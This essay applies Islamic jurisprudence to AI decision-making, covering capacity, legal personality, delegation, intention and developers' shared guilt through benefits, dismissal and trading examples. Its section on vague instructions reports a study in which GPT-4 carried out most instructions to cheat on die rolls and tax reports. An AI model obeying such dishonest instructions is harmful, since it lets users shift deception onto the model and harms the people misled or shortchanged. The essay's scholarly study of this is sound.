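The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, took up AI at its twenty-sixth session in Doha in May 2025. Its published agenda also included the effect of mental illness on legal capacity. Ashaari and colleagues reviewed the thirty-three papers on AI, whose authors came from twenty countries and included muftis and academics. One of the reviewers, Irwan Mohd Subri, had written one of the papers.

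Eight papers dealt mainly with capacity, and all eight argued that AI is not a mukallaf because it lacks sound reason, free will and moral awareness. The reviewers also say that all eight agree that AI fails both grades of capacity, but their summaries show more variety. They rate the paper by the Egyptian scholar Shauqi 'Allam as very firm, leaving no room for fresh reasoning. The Tunisian scholar Samar al-Sa'fi was more open to recognising some of AI's functions within limits.

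Muhammad Akram Lal al-Din of Malaysia listed three possible statuses for AI: no capacity at all, a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or, in certain settings, the potential for a capacity to act. He had in mind commercial matters such as managing property or carrying out automated contracts, and excluded anything that calls for intention and moral awareness. His paper proposed layered responsibility among the people who create, own, program and use a system. Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India, whose paper was not one of the eight, cautiously suggested making AI a legal entity. The authors therefore all agreed about taklif but not about the lower grade of capacity.

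Ashaari and colleagues criticise most of the papers for not separating today's task-specific AI from a future general intelligence that might reason and learn as humans do. The distinction matters a great deal to the argument from function. But they add that even a general intelligence would have no soul and no taklif, so on their view the distinction does not affect whether a machine can be a mukallaf.

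The papers carry only their authors' authority. The council's own text, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is short and does not mention taklif. It treats the development and use of AI as permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. The system must bring benefit and prevent harm.
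3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten individual, societal or national security.
6. Those using it must be honest and transparent, and must document its use properly.

None of these requires a human to make or review the system's decisions. The council also recommended studying whether Islamic law permits giving AI legal personality. All eight papers on capacity had denied that AI is a mukallaf, so the recommendation makes sense only if having legal personality is separate from being a mukallaf.

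### Companies and legal personality

A company can be a legal person without being accountable before God. It can own a building, sign a lease and go bankrupt, but nobody expects it to pray or to stand before God at the Resurrection. Its directors will stand there and answer for what they did in its name.

Modern jurists who accept companies as legal persons cite older institutions as precedents. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani points to the public treasury and the charitable endowment, which has no private owner but can own property and owe money. He also cites the estate of a person who died insolvent, which still has debts although its owner is dead and the heirs are not personally liable. Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee, another Pakistani scholar, has objected that classical jurists attached the dhimma only to human beings. If he is right, the company is a modern addition and a weaker precedent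 for AI.

Ashaari and colleagues accept that a company can hold rights and duties because it has human representatives and a structure of responsibility, but they deny AI the same status because it has no such basis for holding them independently. The objection here cannot be that AI lacks a soul, since a company has none either. Their argument is about institutions, and a legislature could change the facts it relies on by requiring every registered system to have a named human representative and a fund to pay claims, much as an endowment has an administrator and property. According to *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a study from Al-Azhar University, AI has no legal capacity at present, but nothing in Islamic jurisprudence would prevent a future law from giving it a limited capacity or a financial personality if the need arose.

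A law that made the benefits software a legal person with its own fund might help the woman whose claim it refused collect her money faster. The ministry might also be tempted to put too little in the fund and tell her that its own part in the matter was over. The arrangement could limit what a court made the ministry pay, but it would not make the software a mukallaf, and the officials who set it up would still answer to God for it.

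## If accountability cannot be transferred, can judgment still be delegated?

Since the benefits software cannot be guilty of anything, the people who set it to work answer for it. Some writers infer that they should not have let it decide claims in the first place. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Each person answers for his or her own deeds.
2. Guilt does not pass from one person to another.
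3. A machine is not a mukallaf, so it cannot be guilty.
4. So any guilt for a decision that a machine makes stays with human beings.
5. So human beings may not hand the decision over to a machine.

The first four steps hold up well on classical premises, provided we read "any" in step 4 literally, since there may be no guilt if everyone took proper care. But step 5 does not follow from them. Steps 1 and 2 are just as true of a human clerk as of the machine. If the manager tells a clerk to refuse every claim from a certain street, his obedience does not reduce her guilt, yet nobody concludes that she may not employ clerks.

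The clerk and the software differ at step 3 because only the clerk can be guilty along with the manager. This may be a practical reason to prefer the clerk, since a man who fears for his own soul might refuse a wicked order. But it doesn't show that the manager does wrong by using software when she has other safeguards.

The argument needs a further premise to reach step 5. The usual candidate is that the judgment is itself a duty owed in person, as prayer is. This personal-duty premise establishes step 5, but it also rules out delegating to the clerk. It makes the first four steps unnecessary too, because nobody may pass on such a duty, whoever would bear the guilt. A more modest candidate is that a decision may be delegated only to someone competent to make it. This competence premise allows delegation to the clerk and seems to rule out delegation to the machine.

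### Which texts the writers rely on

The five steps combine what different authors say. Jurists mostly rely on step 3. In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Islamic banking, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues (2026) reason that AI has no legal capacity, so responsibility for autonomous transactions stays with accountable human or legal entities. AbuTaleb and colleagues, Albada and the contributors on capacity at Doha also argue from what a machine lacks. These arguments do not strictly need 6:164, because a thing that cannot be guilty could not take over someone's guilt even if guilt were transferable. Razzaq and Razzaq come closer to the verse's principle because they argue from what cannot be transferred.

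Step 1 could equally cite Qur'an 74:38, in which every soul is a pledge for what it has earned. The image comes from debt, with the soul held as security for a person's deeds. Like 6:164, the verse does not settle whom people may employ.

Rehman and Khalid start instead from *taqwa*, or God-consciousness. They cite 2:183, where God prescribes fasting so that believers may attain it, and 49:13, where the noblest person is the most God-conscious. They worry that people who hand interpretation and evaluation to machines become worse at both. Of these writers, they come closest to the personal-duty premise. If fasting is meant to form the person who fasts, nobody can usefully do it for him, and perhaps judging is similar. Even so, an official could presumably maintain a sound conscience without reading every housing claim.

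AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite the hadith in which the Prophet says that everyone is a shepherd and responsible for his flock, and they apply it to developers and executives. The longer version first names the ruler, who answers for all his subjects. No ruler decides all their cases himself, so the hadith is, if anything, evidence that a person can answer fully for work that others do.

### What one person may do for another

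*Wakala*, or agency, is the contract by which one competent person acts for another. Jurists trace it to two accounts of agents who had to use their own judgment. In the first, the sleepers in the cave sent one of them into town with silver to find the purest food (18:19). In the second, the Prophet gave a companion called 'Urwa al-Bariqi a dinar to buy a sheep. 'Urwa bought two, sold one for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and the money, and the Prophet prayed for his trading to prosper.

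An agent may buy, sell, hire, pay debts, argue a lawsuit, contract a marriage and pronounce a divorce. Abu Hanifa wanted the opponent's agreement before a principal sent a representative to court, unless the principal was ill or away, but his purpose was to protect the opponent.

Some delegated decisions were matters of life and death. In a report that al-Bukhari and Muslim both include, a man tells the Prophet that his son worked for another man and committed adultery with that man's wife. Believing that his son would be stoned, the father had given the husband a hundred sheep and a slave girl to ransom him. The Prophet orders their return and sentences the son to a hundred lashes and a year's exile. Then he tells a companion named Unays to go to the wife and, if she confesses, to stone her. She confesses, and Unays carries out the sentence. The Prophet thus refuses to let a father pay to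 spare his son from punishment, but in the same case he delegates a decision on which a woman's life depends.

Other acts cannot be delegated at all. Nobody can perform another person's prayer, swear his oath or give his testimony. Ibn Qudama explains that an oath attaches to the person who swears it, and that a witness reports what he himself saw or heard, which a substitute cannot do. These reasons depend on the kind of act rather than its importance, so even a trivial oath cannot be delegated.

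The schools also disagree about who can be an agent. Shafi'i jurists generally require someone who could validly do the act for himself, so they don't let a child sell goods for a neighbour, though they accept his word when he delivers a gift or lets a visitor into the house. Hanafi jurists require only enough reason to understand what a sale is. A bright ten-year-old can therefore sell on an adult's behalf even though he is not a mukallaf, and the rights and duties of the sale fall on the adult. On the Hanafi view, then, step 3 is not enough to show that a machine can't be an agent. A jurist has to add that the machine, unlike the child, has no understanding or will.

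Public office follows a similar pattern. The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi describes one kind of vizier who governs by his own judgment and needs nearly all the qualifications of a caliph, and another who only carries messages and orders and needs little beyond honesty and good sense. He defends the first kind by citing 20:29–32, where Moses asks God to give him his brother Aaron as a *wazir* to share his task. One derivation he gives for the title is from *wizr*, the word for burden in 6:164, because the vizier carries the ruler's load. Evidently people can share the burden of work, though not of sin.

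The competence premise has its own basis in Qur'an 4:58, where God commands people to deliver trusts to those entitled to them. Ibn Taymiyya built a treatise on government around this verse and applied it to the appointment of officials. The verse is a better starting point than 6:164 for an opponent of automated decisions.

### Whose act must it be?

Al-Shatibi, a jurist of Granada who died in 1388, discusses proxy acts in the *Muwafaqat*, a treatise on the aims of the law that Nu'man Jughaym has abridged for modern readers. He divides what God asks of people into worship and dealings with one another. In dealings, one person may act for another if this still achieves the act's purpose, as with buying, hiring or handing over goods. Nobody can act for another when the purpose can only be achieved in that person. A man cannot eat on his friend's behalf, for example. Nor can he take his brother's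 whipping, because punishment is meant to deter the offender. Anyone can pay a monetary penalty, however. Jurists disagree about whether someone else may pay a monetary expiation, depending on whether they think the payment mainly deters the sinner or mainly makes up for the sin.

Al-Shatibi considers all this too obvious to need proof. He cites the Qur'anic verses only when he turns to worship, where he holds that no one can act for anyone else. These include the line about burdens as it occurs in 35:18, along with 53:39 and several more. He argues that they allow no exceptions, because God revealed them in Mecca to refute people who claimed they could carry one another's burdens, and a rule with exceptions would not have refuted them.

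His other arguments explain why worship differs from paying a debt. A friend can settle a person's debt for him, but the purpose of worship is for the person to humble himself before God, and if a friend prays in his place, only the friend has done that. If proxies could pray, they could also believe or be grateful for other people, which no jurist accepts. Prayer would also stop being a duty, since everyone could choose between praying and hiring someone to pray.

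The reports in which the Prophet lets people fast or make the pilgrimage for a parent are awkward for al-Shatibi's position. He replies that they vary too much to be reliable, and that 'A'isha and Ibn 'Abbas, who passed some of them on, themselves ruled against fasting for others. His main answer is that a few individual reports cannot overturn a principle that is certain. How convincing this is depends on how certain one thinks the principle is. He acknowledges that Ahmad ibn Hanbal accepted every such report that was sound, that al-Shafi'i allowed proxies for the pilgrimage but not for fasting, and that Malik refused both.

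Al-Qarafi, an Egyptian Maliki who died in 1285, had put the test more simply in his *Furuq*, a book on the differences between similar rules. He asks whether an act achieves its benefit regardless of who performs it. Returning a deposit does, because the owner gets his property back either way, but prayer doesn't, because its benefit lies in the humility of the person praying. The pilgrimage is a mixed case, since it costs money but also takes the pilgrim away from home and out of his ordinary clothes, so jurists disagree about it.

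On either test, a machine may help with some religious duties. Iman al-Sudais examines the maxim that, by default, one person cannot perform an act of worship on another's behalf, and gives purely financial worship as the exception. A program that calculates its owner's alms tax and sends the money to the poor falls under that exception. Zulkepli and colleagues report that automated investment advisers are already moving into managing the tax. But a program that recites prayers at dawn does not fulfil anyone's duty to pray.

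The purpose of deciding a housing claim is presumably that people who qualify get the money and others do not. By al-Qarafi's test, this good doesn't depend on who decides the claim. The line about burdens doesn't help the opponent of delegation, because al-Shatibi uses it to rule out proxies in worship but allows them in dealings. The opponent has to show that the purpose of a particular judgment includes something in the person who judges. This is easy to show for forgiving an injury, because the point is that the injured person lets the matter go. For sentencing, the opponent could use Susienka's demand for a judge who appreciates what is at stake. That would not support the personal-duty premise, though, since any humane deputy would meet the demand.

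An official might also regard her work as service to God, which complicates the division between dealings and worship. Al-Shatibi treats legal effect and reward in the next life as separate matters. A man who marries only to look respectable is validly married, however God judges his motive. Similarly, an office may get valid decisions from software, but the official may miss the reward she could have earned by judging with care, though missing a reward is not a sin.

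### The machine as instrument

An agent must understand and accept the task. In the jurists' view, software can do neither, so it cannot be a party to a contract of agency. A person who runs software is using an instrument, and its output counts as that person's own act.

Classical jurists dealt with instruments that do more than a knife does. When a merchant sent an offer by letter, they treated the letter as his speech once the other party read it. A merchant who weighs grain on a false balance is responsible for the short measure, which God condemns (83:1–3).

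The nearest precedent is the hunting dog. God allows believers to eat what trained animals catch for them (5:4), and jurists call the dog the hunter's instrument, although it picks its own route and often its own prey. The Prophet told the hunter 'Adi ibn Hatim not to eat the game if the dog had eaten some of it, because the dog might have been hunting for itself. So something that moves by itself can still be an instrument, provided somebody trained it, sent it, and can reasonably regard the result as what he sent it to do.

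Opponents of delegation may not want to classify the software as an instrument, because the competence premise would then apply to it no more than to a pen. The manager would not have entrusted the decisions to anyone, but would have made several thousand of them herself, using the software. Writers who say both that AI is only a tool and that people must not let it decide are making conflicting claims, because a tool does not decide anything.

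They could answer that some systems are no longer tools. AbuTaleb and colleagues leave room for this, saying that jurists must verify whether AI systems are mere tools or have features that call for new treatment, such as autonomy, learning, and outputs that the programmer neither intended nor could foresee. A system that was more than a tool would resemble a stray dog more than a trained one. The office could not then claim the system's refusals as decisions, and the proper conclusion might be that nobody has yet decided the woman's claim. She would be entitled to have someone decide it.

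### An automated trade

Zulkepli and colleagues discuss software that rebalances a portfolio or executes a sale with no person involved. Following an earlier paper by Miyan Nazir, they ask whether such a transaction meets the Islamic conditions for a contract, especially agency, consent and intention.

Suppose an investor gives money to a firm that runs a trading program, and instructs the firm to hold only shares in a list of companies whose business Islam permits. The investor has appointed the firm as her agent, and the program is the firm's instrument rather than an agent itself. When the program trades, the trade is therefore the firm's act on her behalf. If another program placed the matching order, that order is the act of whoever runs that program, and the contract is between people or companies that a court can summon.

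The parties gave their consent when they set the terms and started the programs. Jurists have long allowed a similar kind of advance consent, in which a principal tells an agent to sell without naming a price. Most of them, unlike Abu Hanifa, require the agent to sell near the market price.

If the program buys shares in a company that came off the list the week before, the firm has exceeded its instructions. The investor may reject the purchase, and the usual rule would leave the firm with the shares. The firm cannot blame the program, which is only its tool. It is harder to say whether the investor's intention covers a trade nobody foresaw.

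No step here requires a person to approve the trade. Zulkepli and colleagues set four conditions for using AI. The first three are a clear purpose, the avoidance of fraud and excessive uncertainty, and clear legal responsibility. Only the fourth keeps a task in human hands, and it concerns religious rulings. They do call AI a supportive tool, which fits awkwardly with trades that nobody supervises, but they respond to such trades by saying who is responsible for them.

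### A dismissal

Suppose a warehouse company uses software that scores its workers and sends a dismissal notice to anyone whose score falls too low. A man loses his job after three late mornings.

Ending a contract is one of what al-Shatibi calls dealings, and employers have always done it through managers. If a husband may authorise another man to pronounce his divorce, it is hard to argue that a dismissal is too serious to delegate. The notice is the employer's act, just as if he had told the worker in person.

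So far this is like the trade, but a dismissal usually also implies an accusation. Most jurists consider a fixed-term contract of hire binding on both sides, so an employer who ends it early needs a ground, such as the worker not doing his work. In 49:6 God tells believers to verify news that an unreliable person brings, in case they harm people in ignorance. In 17:36 He tells them not to follow what they have no knowledge of, and warns that hearing, sight and heart will all be questioned. These verses bind an employer whether he relies on a score or a foreman. If either counts late mornings but not the reasons for them, and the worker was taking his daughter to hospital, the employer wrongs him by dismissing him without knowing whether he was at fault.

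The manager who switched on the software is the company's agent, and an agent may not normally appoint another without permission. She has not broken this rule, because software is an instrument, not an agent. But if the owners hired her for her judgment of people and she used none, they can complain that she did not do the job.

The worker can't make that complaint, because the contract of agency is between her and the company. He can demand a true reason for his dismissal and someone who will answer for it if there was none. If the software had the facts right, including the reasons for his lateness, his objection that no person considered his case would need support beyond 6:164 and the law of agency. He would have to show that dismissing a worker is one of those judgments whose value depends partly on the person who makes them.

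## Can one person's intention cover decisions a machine makes later?

If a firm's trading program buys shares that nobody at the firm had in mind, the purchase is still the firm's act. In Islamic ethics, what a person meant by an act also matters. Automation makes that harder to determine, because a program may act months after anyone last thought about it.

The basic text is a hadith reported by the caliph 'Umar, which al-Bukhari put at the beginning of his collection. In it, the Prophet says that deeds count only by intentions and that each person gets only what he intended. His example is the emigration from Mecca to Medina. Someone who emigrated for God and His Messenger is credited with having done so, while someone who made the same journey for worldly gain or to marry a woman gets credit only for that purpose. Jurists call the purpose behind an act *niyya*, or intention, and they locate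 it in the heart, so reciting a formula without meaning it is no use.

### What intention does in the law

Intention makes an act of worship valid and separates it from habits that look the same. A man who eats nothing from dawn to sunset because he is due for surgery has not fasted, since he did not mean it as worship. Intention also separates one act of worship from another, so money given to a poor man can be the alms tax or a gift, depending on what the giver intends. The Hanafis make an exception for washing before prayer, which they regard as a means of getting clean. In their view, a man who falls into a river can climb out and pray, but the other Sunni schools require him to have intended the washing.

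Some duties can be validly fulfilled without intention, including returning stolen property, paying a debt and washing filth out of a garment. Al-Qarafi's reason, which resembles his test for proxies, is that the owner gets his property back whatever the thief was thinking. Reward and blame before God still depend on intention, so a thief who returns the property only because he is afraid of the police has done what he owed but earns no reward.

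Jurists also discuss how long an intention lasts. A person whose mind wanders during prayer has still prayed, because the law treats his opening intention as continuing until he drops it. For the fast of Ramadan, most schools require a new intention every night. The Malikis let one intention at the start cover the whole month, though someone who breaks off because of illness or travel must renew it. On the Maliki view, one decision can therefore cover a month of fasting, but the person who makes the decision also does the fasting.

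### The argument that nobody means it

Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, describes intention and God-consciousness as inward orientations that determine the validity and value of outward acts. He also argues that AI has no *qalb*, the heart that the Qur'an treats as the seat of understanding. Together, these claims suggest an argument that what a machine produces has no moral value, because acts get their moral value from intention and machines have no intentions.

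The argument works well for worship. Abdelnour uses it against having a robot lead prayer, because leading prayer requires intention and humble reverence as well as good recitation. It works less well for the benefits office. Suppose the software discovers that the office underpaid a man last year and sends him the money. The office has paid its debt, even though nobody there thought about him. A wrongful refusal can likewise harm someone even though the software has no intentions.

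The usual answer is that the user's intention covers the output, and Abdelnour accepts something like this. He writes that the ethical implications of tools come from human intent and application, but also that human biases shape their design, so AI is not neutral in practice.

The reply is easy to accept for a knife, because the person holding it intends each cut. But the manager of the benefits office may have switched on the software in January, and in June it refuses the claim of the woman, whom the manager has never heard of. For the reply to work, the manager's intention in January has to cover a decision in June that the manager did not foresee. Classical and modern jurists have dealt with several cases with this structure.

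### The hunting dog

Jurists treat a trained dog as the hunter's instrument, so the rules about it also determine how far the hunter's intention extends. In *Sahih al-Bukhari, Hadith 5483*, the Prophet tells 'Adi ibn Hatim that he may eat what his trained hounds catch for him, even if they have killed it, provided he mentioned God's name when he let them loose. Jurists usually take "trained" to mean that the dog goes when sent, stops when called and does not eat the catch, though Malik, relying on another report, allowed the hunter to eat what was left after the dog had eaten from it.

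The hunter must also have sent the dog. Most jurists forbid game caught by a dog that ran off on its own. They disagree about a hunter who notices that his dog is already running, names God and urges it on. Abu Hanifa and Ahmad ibn Hanbal accept the catch if the dog then runs faster, while al-Shafi'i rejects it because the hunter did not start the chase.

Ibn Qudama holds that if a hunter names God over his dog with one animal in mind and the dog brings down another, he may eat the catch. But if he names God over an arrow, puts it down and shoots a different one, he may not eat what he hits. Ibn Qudama explains that when a hunter cannot practically name God over the game itself, the ruling depends on the hunting tool. The intention therefore attaches to what the hunter sends and covers what it catches.

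The benefits manager is in much the same position. She meant the software to decide whichever claims came in, so it does not matter that she had never heard of this claimant. But her intention covers only the system she tested and launched. If the supplier replaces it with a version that nobody at the office has examined, she is like the hunter who picked up a different arrow.

'Adi also asked what to do if he found another dog with his own, and the Prophet told him not to eat the catch. *Sahih al-Bukhari 175* gives the reason that 'Adi had named God over his own dog but not the other. In a version on Hadith Unlocked, a website that collects hadith, the hunter adds that he does not know which dog made the catch. Jurists allow the meat if it turns out that another Muslim sent the second dog and named God over it, and the two hunters then share the animal.

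Software often works with other software. The benefits program might send the woman's file to another company's fraud-scoring service and refuse her claim if the score is high. If the manager arranged for the service, she has in effect sent both dogs. If the program found the service on its own, the manager can hardly say that she meant the office to rely on it.

The analogy has limits. Doubt about the second dog is enough to forbid the meat because meat is unlawful until proven lawful, as Usmani explains in *The Islamic Laws of Animal Slaughter*. Most dealings are lawful until proven unlawful, so the same doubt would not necessarily cancel a share purchase. The rules also cover only what the hunter may eat. The woman, unlike the animal, has a claim to be heard, so the refusal could be unfair even if the manager's intention covers it.

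### The archer who dies before the arrow lands

Early Muslim theologians disagreed about whether a person produces the later effects of his act. They called the production of such effects generation (*tawallud*). Bishr ibn al-Mu'tamir, who founded the Baghdad branch of the Mu'tazila, held that people produce all the effects their acts generate. Abu al-Hudhayl, a Mu'tazili from Basra, limited this to effects whose workings the person knows, such as the flight of an arrow or the pain of a blow. His nephew al-Nazzam thought that people produce nothing outside themselves, and that a stone flies because of the nature God has given it. The Ash'aris rejected generation entirely. On their view, God creates the arrow's flight and the wound directly, and we expect one to follow the other only because He usually creates them in that order.

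The theologians tested these views on an archer who shoots at a man and dies while the arrow is in the air. The arrow then kills the man. Abu al-Hudhayl accepted that the archer kills after his own death, through a cause he produced while alive. Opponents mocked the Mu'tazila for believing that the dead kill the living. Al-Khayyat, who defended the school in the late ninth century, replied that a killing must have an agent and an arrow cannot act. He would not attribute the killing to God, so he concluded that the archer was the killer.

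The two sides disagreed about who produces the death, but neither thought the archer was innocent. An Ash'ari can say that the archer answers for shooting, which was his own act, and that he knew God customarily makes arrows wound people. Both accounts allow an intention to count long after the person has stopped having it. If the archer dies before the arrow lands, his intention when he released it still decides whether he is a murderer.

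Al-Shatibi states a broader rule in the *Muwafaqat* that performing a cause counts as performing its effect, whether or not the person intends the effect. He reasons that God has tied effects to causes in a way that people know from experience. A man who sets fire to his stubble on a windy day can't avoid responsibility by saying he was thinking only about his own field.

Abu al-Hudhayl's version of the doctrine fits software badly because his limit depends on whether the person knows how the effect comes about. An archer knows roughly how arrows fly, but the manager probably cannot explain how the software got from a file to a refusal. She would still be the author of the refusal on Bishr's view, but on Abu al-Hudhayl's she might be the author only of launching a system she did not understand, though she could certainly be blamed for that.

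The Hanafis also considered what happens if the facts change while the arrow is in flight. A man shoots at a Muslim, who renounces Islam before the arrow reaches him and so, in classical law, loses legal protection. Abu Hanifa held that the archer owed blood money because he judged the act by the moment of release. His two leading students, Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, judged it by the moment of impact and held that he owed nothing. A similar disagreement could arise over a program that applies the rules in force at its launch to a claim that comes in after they have changed.

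Jurists also asked about an archer who regrets his shot before the arrow lands. Some held that his repentance is complete because he can do nothing more, even though the arrow will still do damage. The manager, however, can switch the software off, which raises the question of whether she must keep watching it after launch in case she needs to.

### One invocation and thousands of chickens

Muslim jurists have already dealt with a machine that performs a religiously regulated act thousands of times a day. Most schools require the slaughterer to mention God's name over an animal for its meat to be lawful, though the Shafi'is only recommend it. The requirement is based on Qur'an 6:121, which forbids eating anything over which God's name has not been mentioned. In an automated poultry plant, a line carries the birds past a rotating blade, and one person switches on the line in the morning.

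Usmani visited mechanized slaughter plants in Canada, South Africa and Réunion. He readily attributes the killing to the person who uses the machine, because a machine has no intellect. The slaughterer is then presumably whoever switched it on. This matches the view that a user's intention attaches to an AI's output, though Usmani was not writing about AI.

Usmani doesn't think that naming God once at the start of the day is enough for machine slaughter. He argues that slaughter is a ritual act whose details God has fixed, and that the jurists who require the invocation require it for a particular animal, shortly before the cut. In one of the rulings he collects, a man names God over a sheep, slaughters it, and then slaughters a second one, thinking that the first invocation covers both. The second sheep is unlawful. In another, a man looks at a flock, names God, then picks out a sheep and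 slaughters it without naming God again, and that sheep is unlawful too. Small interruptions are allowed, such as a drink of water or a change of knife. One invocation can even cover two sheep if a single stroke kills both, but Usmani argues that this exception doesn't help because the machine kills group after group for hours.

Some plants station a worker beside the blade to say God's name as the birds go past. Usmani rejects this as well, because the worker did not start the machine or bring the birds to the blade, and so is not the slaughterer. The birds also pass too quickly for him to name God over each one, and in Canada Usmani saw the worker leave his post for as long as half an hour. A similar objection applies to an official who signs three hundred drafted refusals an hour.

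The strongest argument for the machine compares switching it on with sending out a hunting dog. The hunter names God once, even though the dog may take a long time and kill several animals. Usmani takes this argument seriously, given how much meat a growing Muslim population needs, but says that he is "somewhat unconvinced". The law relaxed the rule for hunters because they cannot name God over an animal that is running away, and this reason does not apply to a chicken on a hook. He therefore declined to rule in favour of the machine. Plants could also replace the blade with about four Muslim workers, who take turns to cut by hand and name God over each bird. Plants in Réunion and near Durban did this, and he reports that output in Réunion did not fall.

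*Animal Slaughters* (1997), a resolution of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, is more permissive. It calls for slaughter by hand in principle but allows machines for poultry if the other conditions are met. One invocation may cover several animals as long as the process is not interrupted, and someone must repeat it after any break. This resembles the Maliki rule for Ramadan, though the resolution does not make the comparison. A recording of the invocation does not count, but the meat is still lawful if the slaughterer forgets to say it.

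Usmani requires a separate invocation for each bird because slaughter is a ritual. Deciding housing claims is not, so his rule gives little support for requiring a human to approve every automated decision. Both he and the Academy accept that a person's act can continue through a machine, but they disagree about how often God's name must be said. The Academy lets one invocation cover an unbroken run, even in a ritual matter. It seems hard to require more for housing claims, where the law requires no invocation. The Academy's refusal to accept a recorded invocation is perhaps more useful, because it suggests that a machine can extend an act a person intended but cannot supply the intention.

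### What a vague instruction shows

The cases so far assume that the person had a definite intention when the process began, but people who use AI may prefer not to have one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in thirteen experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 Americans recruited online saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing rules for what to report for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

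About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with training data and 15% with the dial. A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their results were very similar to those in the first experiment.

The finding that only 15% were honest probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat, because the researchers counted only the extreme "accuracy" setting as honest. They classed someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit as a partial cheat. The stakes were also small, with a maximum bonus of 60 cents. But a Max Planck Institute for Human Development release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of the participants who used the dial cheated to the full extent, which is hard to explain as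 a misunderstanding.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a chatbot. In the die-roll task, requests to cheat were not significantly more common in the chatbot's instructions than in the human's. In a second task, people had to report earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the chatbot to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than the human (85.0%).

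The bigger difference was in obedience. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, compared with 42% for human agents, although the humans lost money by refusing. In the tax task the figures were 61% and 26%. The best remedy Köbis and colleagues found was to add an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. The models are all from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the human figures support the earlier suggestion that a clerk might refuse a wicked order. A human agent has intentions of his own, so he can stop someone else's bad intention from taking effect.

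Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". He never asked the machine to cheat, but jurists place intention in the heart, where God sees it, so his wording alone would not be a good defence.

A human judge has to work from evidence, as in the law of divorce. If a husband uses the plain word for divorce, the judge holds him to it. If he tells his wife that she is "cut off", the judge has to find out what he meant. In some cases the Hanafis rely on the circumstances, for instance when she had just asked him for a divorce. The circumstances also make the meaning clear in the die-roll task. The rolls were already fixed, so the only way to earn more was to report them falsely, and the vague instruction to "maximize profit"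 could only mean that.

The Qur'an also condemns people who arranged for a forbidden act to happen without them. In 7:163, fish come to a seaside town only on the Sabbath, when God has forbidden the people to catch them. Commentators relate that the people set their nets on Friday and collected the fish on Sunday. God still punished them as Sabbath-breakers. Ibn Taymiyya cites the story against legal tricks in general. Setting the nets in advance did not free the people of responsibility, because they set them in order to catch fish on the Sabbath.

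An instruction to the benefits software to "reduce spending" is harder to judge because there are honest ways to do it, such as catching false claims. A manager who chose this setting without foreseeing that it would refuse honest claimants may be covered by 33:5, where God blames people for what their hearts intend but not for their mistakes. But if she was told that the cheapest setting saves money mainly by refusing people who are unlikely to appeal, and she chose it anyway, she intended those refusals, even if she never learns who was refused.

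## Do developers share the burden of what others do with their systems?

The manager who chose the cheapest setting is accountable for the refusals she intended, but somebody else built that setting and sold it to her. Several well-known texts suggest that the engineers share responsibility, although the rule that nobody bears another's burden might seem to clear them because she was the one who used it.

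In 16:25 God speaks of Meccans who dismissed the revelation as old fables. On the Day of Judgment they will bear their own burdens in full, and some of the burdens of the people they misled. In 29:13 the people who falsely promised to carry the believers' sins will carry other loads besides their own. They will not relieve anybody of a sin, but they will carry more than if they had never made the promise.

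Two hadiths extend this to people who set an example. In Muslim's collection, the Prophet asks for alms for destitute tribesmen who have arrived in Medina. One man brings a heavy bag, and others follow him with food and clothing. The Prophet says that whoever starts a good practice has its reward and the reward of those who act on it, and whoever starts a bad one bears its burden and the burden of those who act on it. In the other hadith, Adam's son, who killed his brother, bears a share of the blood of everyone murdered since, because he was the first to establish the practice of killing.

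### Adding guilt without dividing it

Commentators reconcile these texts with 6:164 by saying that the initiator carries the guilt of initiating. quran.is' *Surah Al-Ankabut (Ayah 12)* explains that leading people astray is itself a great sin, added to the offender's other sins. The followers still bear all of their own sins. *Sunan Ibn Majah*, one of the six standard Sunni hadith collections, similarly reports that a caller to misguidance who is followed bears a burden equal to his followers', without reducing theirs.

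Commentators disagree about the Arabic word *min* in Quran 16:25, which can mean "some of" or "of the kind of". Al-Qurtubi chooses the second meaning, so that those who call others to error bear the like of all their followers' burdens. The short commentary *al-Jalalayn*, as *Quran 16:25 Surah Nahl ayat 25 Tafsir Ibn Katheer in English* gives it, has "some". A commentary on the website Tohed, citing al-Sha'rawi, also prefers "some" and limits it to the sins that the followers committed at the misleaders' instigation. The readings are probably compatible. If a man is talked into fraud and also beats his brother, the person who persuaded him answers for the fraud but not the beating.

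Suppose a man releases a program that steals card details and urges people to use it, and 1,000 people each use it once. Sin can't be measured, but call the guilt of each theft one unit. Under the hadith, each thief bears a full unit, and the inviter bears the equivalent of all 1,000, plus his guilt for making the program. If each theft's guilt were instead split equally between thief and inviter, each thief would bear half a unit and the inviter 500. Under the hadith's rule, another 1,000 thieves would roughly double the inviter's guilt without reducing that of the first 1,000. If nobody used the program, he would bear only the guilt of making and promoting it.

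So neither the thieves nor the person who invited them can reduce their own burden by blaming the other. The shares do not have to add up to the harm done, and a contributor's share does not shrink because many others worked on the same system.

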